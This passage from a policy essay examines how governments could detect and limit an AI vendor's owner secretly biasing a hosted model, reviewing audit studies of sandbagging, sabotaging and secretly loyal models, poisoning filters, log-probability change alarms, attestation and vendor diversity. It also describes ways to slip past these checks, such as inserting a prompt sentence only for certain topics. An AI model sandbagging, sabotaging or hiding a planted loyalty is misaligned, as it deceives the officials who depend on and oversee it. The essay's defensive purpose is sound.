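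The tests may also be easier than a real audit. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. Within each group, the models showed the quirk about equally strongly, but some training methods made them much easier to audit than others. When the researchers mixed the quirk into a developer's normal training process, their tools often had more trouble finding it. A vendor's owner could do the same, so the published success rates probably overstate how well the same tools would work against one.

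### Missed models and false accusations

An audit can also wrongly accuse an honest vendor, and a ministry that relied on it might then exclude that vendor. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners ran a game in which auditors tried to identify models that were sandbagging, or concealing their real abilities during tests. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that the auditors classified only one of five models correctly and wrongly accused all three honest ones. After they were allowed to retrain the models, they classified two of five correctly.

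Auditors did much better when the model made no attempt to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. A human auditor identified all five correctly within two hours. The automated agent that had questioned the models flagged only one of the three saboteurs in its summary. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two among thousands of conversations, and the human auditor found it by reading those with the highest scores for suspicious behaviour. A government should therefore budget for people to read the conversations as well as for software to produce them.

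### Checking the vendor's records

Banerjee and Aarne recommend three kinds of check that together cover the model's whole history. The first, infrastructure security, controls who can change the weights and data. Several people should have to authorise a release, and someone independent should confirm that it matches the version they authorised. Ideally the vendor would also record every step of training, but that would need an impractical amount of storage.

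Data auditing examines the model's training data. It includes storing the data where nobody can alter it, recording each item's source, and planting known bad examples to see whether the filters catch them. Filters alone are not enough, because a model can learn a backdoor from very little text. In one calculation, a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text would still fail if poison made up about 0.0003% of a very large training set. An owner could also have examples added after the filter has run, so records of who added what are more valuable than a better filter.

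The third check, model auditing, tests the model itself after each stage of training. Banerjee and Aarne expect questioning alone to find broad political bias but miss backdoors and secret loyalties, so they want auditors to have the weights and, where possible, the training data. In *AuditBench*, tools that only prompt the model did better than most of those that examined its activations, which seems to weaken the case for giving auditors the weights. That result may not apply to backdoors, because the models tested often showed their behaviour in ordinary conversation, unlike a model with a backdoor. The AI agents doing the auditing were also poor at using what the activation tools showed them, so better auditors might get more out of the same access.

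All three checks depend on the owner's staff, so an outside inspector would need to receive the records as the vendor creates them.

### Starting from the owner's interests

Auditors in these experiments had to search a huge range of possible objectives. *AuditBench* found that agents often saw relevant evidence without guessing the behaviour behind it. Having a suspected owner narrows the search considerably, because auditors can list the owner's companies, competitors, political causes and public disputes before questioning the model. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), outside auditors did somewhat better when they knew the beneficiary, but they still missed most cases.

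The list would have to go beyond what the public knows, because the founder might have a hidden stake in a supplier or want to help a friend's company.

### A paired test for favouritism

A ministry could look for favouritism by asking the model two versions of the same question, one about the founder's company and one about a rival. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) uses this approach to study bias towards people, changing a single attribute such as sex. If anything else changed, testers could not tell what caused a difference in the answers. Unlike the New York Times test of Grok, which compared different prompts, the ministry's test would compare companies under the same prompt.

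For the broadband example, it could work like this:

1. Procurement staff write 400 realistic tasks, such as scoring a bid or summarising complaints.
2. They make two copies of each task, identical except for the company's name.
3. They run each copy in a fresh conversation, mixed in with ordinary work to disguise the test.
4. People who cannot see the company names score how favourable each answer is, from 0 to 100.
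5. Staff subtract the rival's score from the founder's company's score for each task and average the results.

Suppose the founder's company scores 4 points higher on average, and the differences between paired scores have a standard deviation of 20. The standard error, which measures how far chance alone would typically move the average, is:

20 / √400 = 1 point

A gap of 4 points is four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. With only 25 tasks, the standard error would be 4 points, and the same gap could easily be due to chance.

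The model might favour the founder's company because the company has a better reputation. To check this, staff should run the same tasks on another vendor's model. If that model favours the company by 3 points, the unexplained gap is 1 point. Its standard error is about 1.4 points if both models' scores vary equally, so the test would not be good evidence of special treatment. If the other model shows no gap, the ministry should investigate. It should also run the tasks on the last approved version, which could show when the preference began.

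The wording of test questions can distort an audit's results. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) compared political questions made from fixed templates with questions written by a language model. The templated questions generally produced more polarised answers from both GPT 5.4 mini and Grok 4.3. The ministry should therefore use tasks in several styles, including some adapted from its own past work.

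Even a large gap would not prove that the founder had ordered anything. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models preferred whichever company they were told had made them, along with its chief executive. Testers could repeat the tasks after telling the model that it was another company's product. If the gap disappeared, a planted preference would be less likely. The ministry should not use the model to compare bids in either case, because the harm to a rival bidder is the same.

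This test would probably catch a crude instruction in the system prompt or a broad preference in the weights. It would miss a preference that appears only with a trigger the tasks do not contain. If the trigger were a phrase in the company's own bid, changing the name would leave the phrase in both copies, and the two scores would not differ. Staff could look for such a trigger by having the model score the original bid and a careful paraphrase, which should receive similar scores.

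Swapping company names in a bid could also miss a bias that never mentions the company. For example, a founder who sells satellite broadband could have the model exaggerate the cost of laying cable. Copies of a satellite bid under different company names would benefit equally, so testers should also compare how the model treats different technologies.

### Who should audit the models?

The Foundation for American Innovation, a US policy group, argues that the executive branch should not be the only auditor. Federal agencies have good reason to look for a model that favours its developer or a foreign power, but much less reason to look for one that favours the president or agency leaders.

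Those officials also have power over vendors through contracts, export licences and antitrust cases. They could press a company to plant a loyalty to them in its model, or a company might slant its model unasked because it expected their approval. The Foundation compares this with the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts it considered misinformation. Two lower courts found that the pressure was probably unconstitutional. The Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, and did not decide whether the pressure was lawful.

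The Foundation proposes an evaluator that answers to Congress, either within GAO or as a new body. It would have legal authority to test the models that government offices use, report to Congress and publish what it could. Vendors might welcome it, because a company under pressure to plant a loyalty could truthfully say that the evaluator would detect it. Until Congress acts, the Foundation wants independent researchers to begin testing commercial models.

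That reply would be truthful only if audits were much better than they are now. The interim plan has a similar weakness, because outside researchers testing commercial products would have the same access as the team that failed in Marks's game. A law creating the evaluator would need to guarantee it access to weights and training records.

A congressional committee chairman could also press the evaluator to treat one party's views as neutral, and Banerjee and Aarne warn that any government assessment of ideological bias can become politicised. Testing whether a model favours the owner's companies should be less contentious, because the paired test does not require a definition of political neutrality. Even if the evaluator reports that a model is biased, it might not be able to make an agency stop using the model.

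Executive agencies are reasonable first auditors for owner tampering because a biased model would harm their own work. The exception is an owner close to the president, such as Musk during his time in government, whom officials might hesitate to investigate. A second auditor outside the executive branch would be most useful in that case.

Private auditors are another option. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving them confidential access to developers' models, training processes, records and staff. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard terms would stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor. Without such terms, the founder could choose one, much as foreign owners chose the trustees who were supposed to restrain them.

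Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. They also warn that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. A congressional evaluator that published one report a year would therefore tell officials little about the version they were using. It would need to receive each new version, repeat its tests, and have people available to follow up suspicious results.

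## Which protections work for a hosted, frequently updated model

An owner can have staff alter a model's weights before the government approves them, alter the approved version later, change its prompts or sources, or withdraw the service. No single protection works against all four. The table shows how well each protection works alone against an owner who gives the order secretly, assuming the government has set it up competently.

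| Protection | Weights altered before approval | Version altered after approval | Changed prompts or sources | Withdrawal of service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change to the owner's voting power | Does nothing | Prevents | Prevents | Limits the damage |
| Contract clauses | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
| Isolation | Does nothing | Prevents | Prevents | Limits the damage |
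| Separate operator | Does nothing | Prevents | Prevents | Limits the damage |
| Escrow | Does nothing | Reveals | Reveals | Limits the damage |
| Attestation | Does nothing | Prevents | Prevents | Does nothing |
| Audits | Reveals | Reveals | Reveals | Does nothing |
| Several vendors | Reveals | Reveals | Reveals | Limits the damage |

Several of these ratings are debatable. The rating for voting power depends on proxy holders controlling a subsidiary that runs the model on its own servers. If the parent company hosts the model, the proxy agreement doesn't stop the parent's engineers from editing the prompt.

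A contract can require the vendor to give notice of changes, but the vendor is unlikely to comply when its owner wants a change kept secret. The contract row therefore reflects the agency's rights to suspend the service and claim compensation. These rights are useful only after someone has found the tampering by other means.

Attestation prevents a change only if the agency's gateway refuses to use servers that fail the check. If the gateway just records the failure, the agency can detect the change but not prevent it. Search is a weak point for both attestation and a separate operator, because an approved assistant may still send its searches to an index that the vendor runs. The owner could then have staff push a report of an outage far down the results. An isolated copy avoids this by not searching the live web, but that also makes it less useful.

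The audit rating for altered weights is the most generous in the table. Lamerton and Roger found that auditors who could only question a model rarely detected a planted loyalty, even when they knew whom it favoured. Auditors with the weights and training records should do better, but the table's "reveals" should be read as "sometimes reveals". Escrow is rated "does nothing" in the same column because the deposited copy would have the same bias.

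None of the protections in the table prevents an owner from training a bias into a model before delivery or from refusing to supply the next version. The government can control what happens to a copy it has approved, but it has much less power over how the vendor makes the next version.

US policy for national security systems now aims for roughly what the table's last three columns describe. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed on June 5, 2026, directs agencies to ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary possesses the capability" to disable an AI system they depend on, or to materially modify it without federal approval. Unlike the foreign-ownership rules, the memorandum covers vendors with American owners.

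The memorandum's word "capability" sets a high standard. A vendor that hosts a model can change it even if the contract forbids it, so only isolation, a separate operator or attestation with a gateway would meet that standard. But the memorandum also lets agencies rely on "contractual clauses or other means", so an agency could end up with only the vendor's promise. Outsiders can't easily tell which approach the Pentagon has chosen. According to the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), sent in July, the department had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails" against misuse.

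### An order under contract clauses alone

Suppose an agency uses a hosted assistant to answer staff questions about suppliers. The vendor's founder, who also owns a broadband company, wants the assistant to make that company's outages sound slightly less serious. The answers would stay polite and mostly accurate.

If the agency's only protection is its contract, the vendor's controlling owner can tamper with the model with the help of one engineer who can edit the system prompt. That engineer may be the only other person who notices. Agency staff who see an outage described as "brief" would have no reason to object. White House rules on unbiased AI would not necessarily lead to a check either, because they allow vendors to evaluate their own models (Hickok, 2026, *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*).

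The agency could add a cheap check for changes to the model. A language model assigns probabilities to the candidates for each next piece of text, and some services return the logarithms of the highest ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent services the single letter "x" every hour and tested whether the average log probabilities had shifted. In experiments on five small models, the method detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 or more for the two older methods they tried.

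Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 services from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. When they asked some providers about the earlier changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius would not give details.

An extra sentence in the system prompt should set off this alarm, because the model reads the prompt before every question, though the experiments didn't test prompt edits. The founder could avoid the alarm by having the sentence inserted only when a question mentions broadband. The alarm also can't distinguish tampering from a routine software update. Only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, returned the necessary data, so an agency that wants this test should require the data in its contract.

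After an alarm, the agency could suspend the assistant and ask for the prompt's edit history. If the vendor refused or supplied a false history, the agency would have grounds for suspicion but little evidence. It also wouldn't know when the bias began, so it couldn't tell which past decisions to reopen.

### The same order with a separate operator and attestation

Now suppose another company runs the assistant and the agency's gateway accepts only software the agency has signed. The founder's engineer can no longer access the running prompt. The founder could submit the new sentence as an update, but a reviewer at the agency would read it. Changing the prompt secretly would require help from the operator's staff and from whoever certifies the hardware.

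The founder would more likely have the preference trained into the next release. That takes weeks and involves the people who choose the training examples and anyone who reviews their work. They are the most likely to notice, and one of them might report it. The operator could also catch the preference by comparing how the old and new versions answer questions about the founder's companies. If nobody thought to ask those questions, the agency would probably sign the release.

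The agency could do much more than it could under a contract alone. It could refuse the release, or go back to the previous version the day it became suspicious. Its records would show which version had produced each answer, so it could identify and repeat every supplier comparison made with the suspect version. The founder could still stop supplying new versions, but the operator would keep the current one running if its licence allowed this.

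### The same order with an isolated copy and audits

With an isolated copy, the founder again has to use the weights and needs the same training staff. This time the auditors also receive the weights and training records, so the founder needs the record keepers to remove or disguise the examples about broadband. Each additional person makes a leak more likely.

The auditors could search the training data for mentions of the founder's companies and test whether the model treats those companies differently from others. If they found a preference, the agency could reject the version, ask for a retrained one and keep using the old copy. If they missed it, investigators could still examine the saved weights later.

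For most agencies, a separate operator with attestation is a better choice than isolation, whose expense and loss of live search are hard to justify for questions about suppliers. It blocks the quick, easy methods of tampering and leaves the founder with one that is slow and involves more people. The agency should also test each release for favouritism before signing it.

### How far review puts an agency behind

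All of this depends on reviewing updates, and vendors release them often. If a review takes *R* days and the vendor releases a version every *T* days, the agency is on average this many versions behind:

*R* / *T*

If a review takes 30 days and the vendor releases a new version every 60 days, the ratio of review time to release interval is 0.5. The agency is one version behind for the first 30 days after each release and up to date for the next 30. If the vendor releases every 10 days instead, the ratio is 3 and the agency never catches up.

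The same ratio gives the average number of reviews under way at once. At 0.5, one team is busy half the time, while at 3 the agency needs three teams working continuously. If each review cost $100,000, the annual bill would rise from about $600,000 to about $3.7 million.

An agency with only one team would have to skip versions. If it began each review with the newest release and a new version came out every 10 days, it would review one version in three and always be three to five versions behind. Each review would also cover more changes, which would make a small bias harder to find.

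Counting how many versions an agency is behind can exaggerate the problem. In both examples, a model is 30 days old when the agency installs it, and three small releases in that time may matter less than one large one. Agencies can also review some parts of a system faster than others. If the vendor edits the prompt once a week and an official takes a day to read the new text, the agency's prompt is on average a seventh of a version behind.

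The June memorandum requires rigorous testing, but it also gives national security agencies 120 days to change their purchasing so that they can adopt the most advanced models quickly, "closing the capability gap" with the public. Agencies can meet both demands only by speeding up reviews, through automated tests and early access to training records, or by accepting less thorough ones.

### Urgent fixes and how an owner could misuse them

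A 30-day review is too slow for a security hole that attackers are already using, so the agency needs a fast route for fixes that leave weights, prompts, filters and routing rules unchanged. A signature that expires after 72 hours limits the risk from a bad fix only if renewing it requires a full review. Otherwise the founder could have staff resubmit the same change every three days indefinitely.

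The founder could also bundle a real fix with an unwanted change. The vendor might announce a serious security flaw and offer the fix only in its next full release, which contains the biased weights. The agency would then have to choose between keeping the flaw and adopting a model it had not tested. To prevent this, the contract should require the vendor to provide separate fixes for each approved version for a fixed period, such as a year.

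If the vendor marks 20 updates a month as urgent, the official on call will probably stop reading them closely. The agency should review every urgent update afterward and suspend the vendor's use of the fast route if several were not urgent.

If attackers discover a phrase that makes the assistant reveal confidential documents, a proper fix might require new weights, which the fast route should still exclude. In the meantime, the agency could cut off the assistant's access to those documents or switch to another vendor's model.

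### Buying from several vendors

In early 2026, the Pentagon found it awkward to depend on one AI supplier. Anthropic had until recently been the only vendor approved for classified military use, according to The Star's *Trump signs AI memo addressing issues in Anthropic-Pentagon feud* (2026). After the two fell out, the Pentagon "made sure that we had multiple different providers", Emil Michael said in the San Mateo Daily Journal's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI*. DefenseScoop (2026) lists eight companies that had signed agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks by May 1: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

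A second vendor is the simplest protection if the first withdraws its service. This works only if the agency keeps the second account active and has already tested its work on that vendor's model, because an unused contract would be of little help when the first service stopped.

Using several vendors can also expose a biased answer. Forethought suggests that AI systems from different developers could monitor each other in high-stakes settings, which would limit the harm from one with a secret loyalty. A simpler start would be for an agency to send a random 5% of its questions to a second model. If staff asked 100 questions a year about broadband, the chance that at least one went to both models would be 99%, but with only ten questions it would be 40%. Someone would still have to compare the two answers and notice the difference.

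When a decision involves scores, the agency can also limit the damage from an unnoticed bias by using the median, or middle score, from several models. Suppose three models score the founder's bid at 70, 72 and 95. The average is 79, but the median is 72. If only one model has been tampered with, it can't push the median above the higher of the other two scores.

Checking one vendor's model against another's works only if the vendors are independent, and the Pentagon's eight vendors are not fully independent. Microsoft held more than a quarter of OpenAI's equity in October 2025. TechSpot notes that Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle also supply the computing that AI models run on, so an order from one cloud company's managers could affect several models at once. An agency should ask who owns and who hosts each model before treating it as an independent check. Models trained on much of the same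 public text may also share a bias, in which case their agreement proves little.

Buying from more vendors gives an agency more review work. If three vendors each release a version every 10 days and each review takes 30 days, the agency will have nine reviews under way at once. It could reduce this work by fully reviewing only its main model and using the others just for comparison and emergencies.

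### Golden shares and stakes in AI companies

Governments can also seek power inside the company, for example through a golden share, which lets its holder veto certain decisions however little of the company it owns. The US government obtained its first golden share in June 2025, as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy US Steel.

The government's share in U.S. Steel gives it no claim on profits. The government can appoint one director and veto decisions such as closing plants, moving the headquarters or transferring jobs abroad, according to *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, a comment in the Harvard Law Review. The charter clause in Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* voids any act taken without the government's required consent.

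The veto has worked at least once. In September 2025 the White House blocked US Steel's decision to stop processing raw steel at a plant in Granite City, Illinois, and the company complied, according to Transport Topics. Stopping a plant's main work takes months and is impossible to hide. Withdrawing an AI service from the government is similar enough that a veto could be useful, especially if the vendor had to give notice first. A legal veto on withdrawal would be a stronger protection than anything in the table, though a court might have to enforce it.

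A golden share would do very little about the biased assistant. The founder would not ask the government's director for permission to add a sentence to the prompt, and declaring the edit void afterward would not correct the answers staff had already used. The director could ask for change logs but would be one person on a board that the founder elects.

The government also had leverage over Nippon Steel that it lacks over a domestic founder. The law it used covers foreign acquisitions of US businesses, so a golden share in a US-owned AI company would need the owner's consent or a new law. According to the Harvard comment, the US Steel share is legally sound partly because its terms do not appear to restrict any constitutional right. A veto over what a chatbot may tell the public would be much more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge.

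Several proposals in 2026 would give the government ordinary equity in AI companies. Trump, who had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, considered one in OpenAI (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). In July, OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5%, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* that Sam Altman was suggesting other leading AI companies do the same.

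Senator Bernie Sanders proposed taking half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax. According to *AI*, a critical analysis by the American Action Forum, a US policy group, he wants the government to use its votes and board seats to block harmful decisions. Even OpenAI's voluntary gift of shares would require Congress to at least create a fund and choose an agency to hold them.

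Owning shares in the vendor would not necessarily give the government control. Suppose a company has 100 shares, and the founder's 29 carry ten votes each while the other 71 carry one. The founder has 290 of 361 votes, or 80%. If the company issued 100 new one-vote shares to the government, the government would own half the company, but the founder would still have 290 of 461 votes, or 63%. Issuing the government a 5% stake in one-vote shares instead would reduce the founder's share of the votes by only about one percentage point.

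If the government got enough votes to replace the board, it could dismiss a founder who tampered with the model, but it would still need another way to find out about the tampering.

### Replacing the owner's power with the government's

Officials could use a golden share or a large government stake to bias the model themselves. R Street, a free-market policy institute, asks whether the executive branch would influence model outputs and content policies. It cites Renault, where the French government raised its stake from 15% to almost 20% in 2015 and used double voting rights to defeat a proposal from the company's board. R Street chose its examples to argue against state ownership, though it concedes that one of them, Airbus, became a real competitor to Boeing. Still, Renault shows that a government can use a minority stake to control a particular decision.

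The US Steel share strengthens the objection because it concentrates power in one person. According to Spotlight PA (2025), the company's charter requires the written consent of Donald J. Trump or his designee while he is president, then passes that power to the Treasury and Commerce departments. The charter names Trump specifically, although the White House said the share belongs to whoever is president. In *Letter of November 20, 2025*, Trump (2025) told the company that he held the share and named two Commerce Department officials to act as his designee and the government's director.

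Other governments have gone further with companies that influence what people read. Fortune (2025) describes small stakes that the Chinese state holds in social media companies, and mentions reports of others in units of Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In Russia, a foundation that outside observers regard as a government proxy can temporarily replace the management of Yandex, the country's most popular search engine.

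Government stakes in companies across the industry would also weaken the case for buying from several vendors. The American Action Forum warns that government directors at competing companies would represent the same owner and could steer the entire industry. An agency that compared three models to detect a bias would miss it if officials had pressed all three companies to introduce the same one.

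The arguments for government golden shares are fair for steel plants but much less convincing for a chatbot that millions of people ask about politics, because officials would be influencing the information voters use to judge them. Supporters can argue that an elected government is more accountable than a founder nobody can dismiss, and that companies agree to the terms. The Harvard comment adds that a golden share lets the two sides negotiate each decision instead of relying on fixed rules.

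The objection is weaker against a golden share that only lets the government stop a vendor from withdrawing service, because such a share would not let officials choose what a model says. It could still force a company to keep supplying its model for a use the company considered wrong, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests, so the share should last only long enough for the government to change vendors.

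Approving each update also gives officials power, but only over the government's copy. They could reject an unbiased version until the vendor supplied one whose answers flattered the president. Agency staff would then receive slanted answers, while the public's version stayed the same. This is a smaller danger than officials controlling the company, and using an evaluator outside the executive branch is a better response to it than leaving the owner unchecked.

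Current checks on the government's own use of AI are limited. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that vendors often can't monitor government use because their contracts forbid them from keeping the data, and that legislatures often lack access. It proposes keeping comprehensive logs of government AI use as federal records and letting whistleblowers in national security agencies speak to Congress.

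US policy has since moved in the other direction. On November 20, 2026, Trump ordered federal contractors to notify the White House immediately of congressional requests about their work with the executive branch. The order also requires them to withhold communications that the White House or the contracting agency considers privileged, according to a summary published with Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026).

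If a committee asked a vendor to say who had ordered a change to a model, the White House would therefore learn of the request at once and might try to block part of the answer. Congress could make blocking harder by requiring the operator to automatically send it a copy of every change record, including the name of the person who asked for the change.
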